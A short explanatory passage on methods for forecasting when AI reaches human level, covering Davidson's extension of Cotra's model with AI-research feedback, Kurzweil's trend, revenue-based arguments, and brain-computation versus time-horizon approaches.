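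Many current forecasts also include the effect of AI on AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also includes feedback, but his curve does not change when machines reach human level. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 whether AI systems that could think thousands of times faster than people would develop new computers much faster than the old trend. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the trend going.

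Some forecasters also look at revenue, because they expect systems that can do a large share of human work to earn a large share of what employers now pay for it. Cotra used a version of this argument in 2020, when she doubted the lifetime anchor partly because AI should already have been adding much more to the economy if the anchor were right. Revenue is hard to fake for long, but it depends on prices and competition, and it may lag behind what the systems can do.

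Later forecasters use estimates of the brain's computation mainly in models that need a total amount of training computation as an input. Davidson's model uses Cotra's anchors, and the economic model *GATE* builds on Carlsmith's estimate. Forecasts based on time horizons need no such figure. They still use people as the standard, but they measure how long a person takes to do a task instead of how many operations the brain performs.
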